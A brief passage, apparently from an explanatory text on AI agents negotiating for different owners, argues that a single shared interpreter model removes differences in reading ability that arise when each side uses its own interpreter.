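Using one interpreter for everyone also removes the difference in reading ability, since it reads a weak player's strategy as carefully as a strong player's. Agents negotiating for different owners would normally each use their own interpreter, and the weaker interpreter would misread more often, unless both sides agreed to trust the same model.
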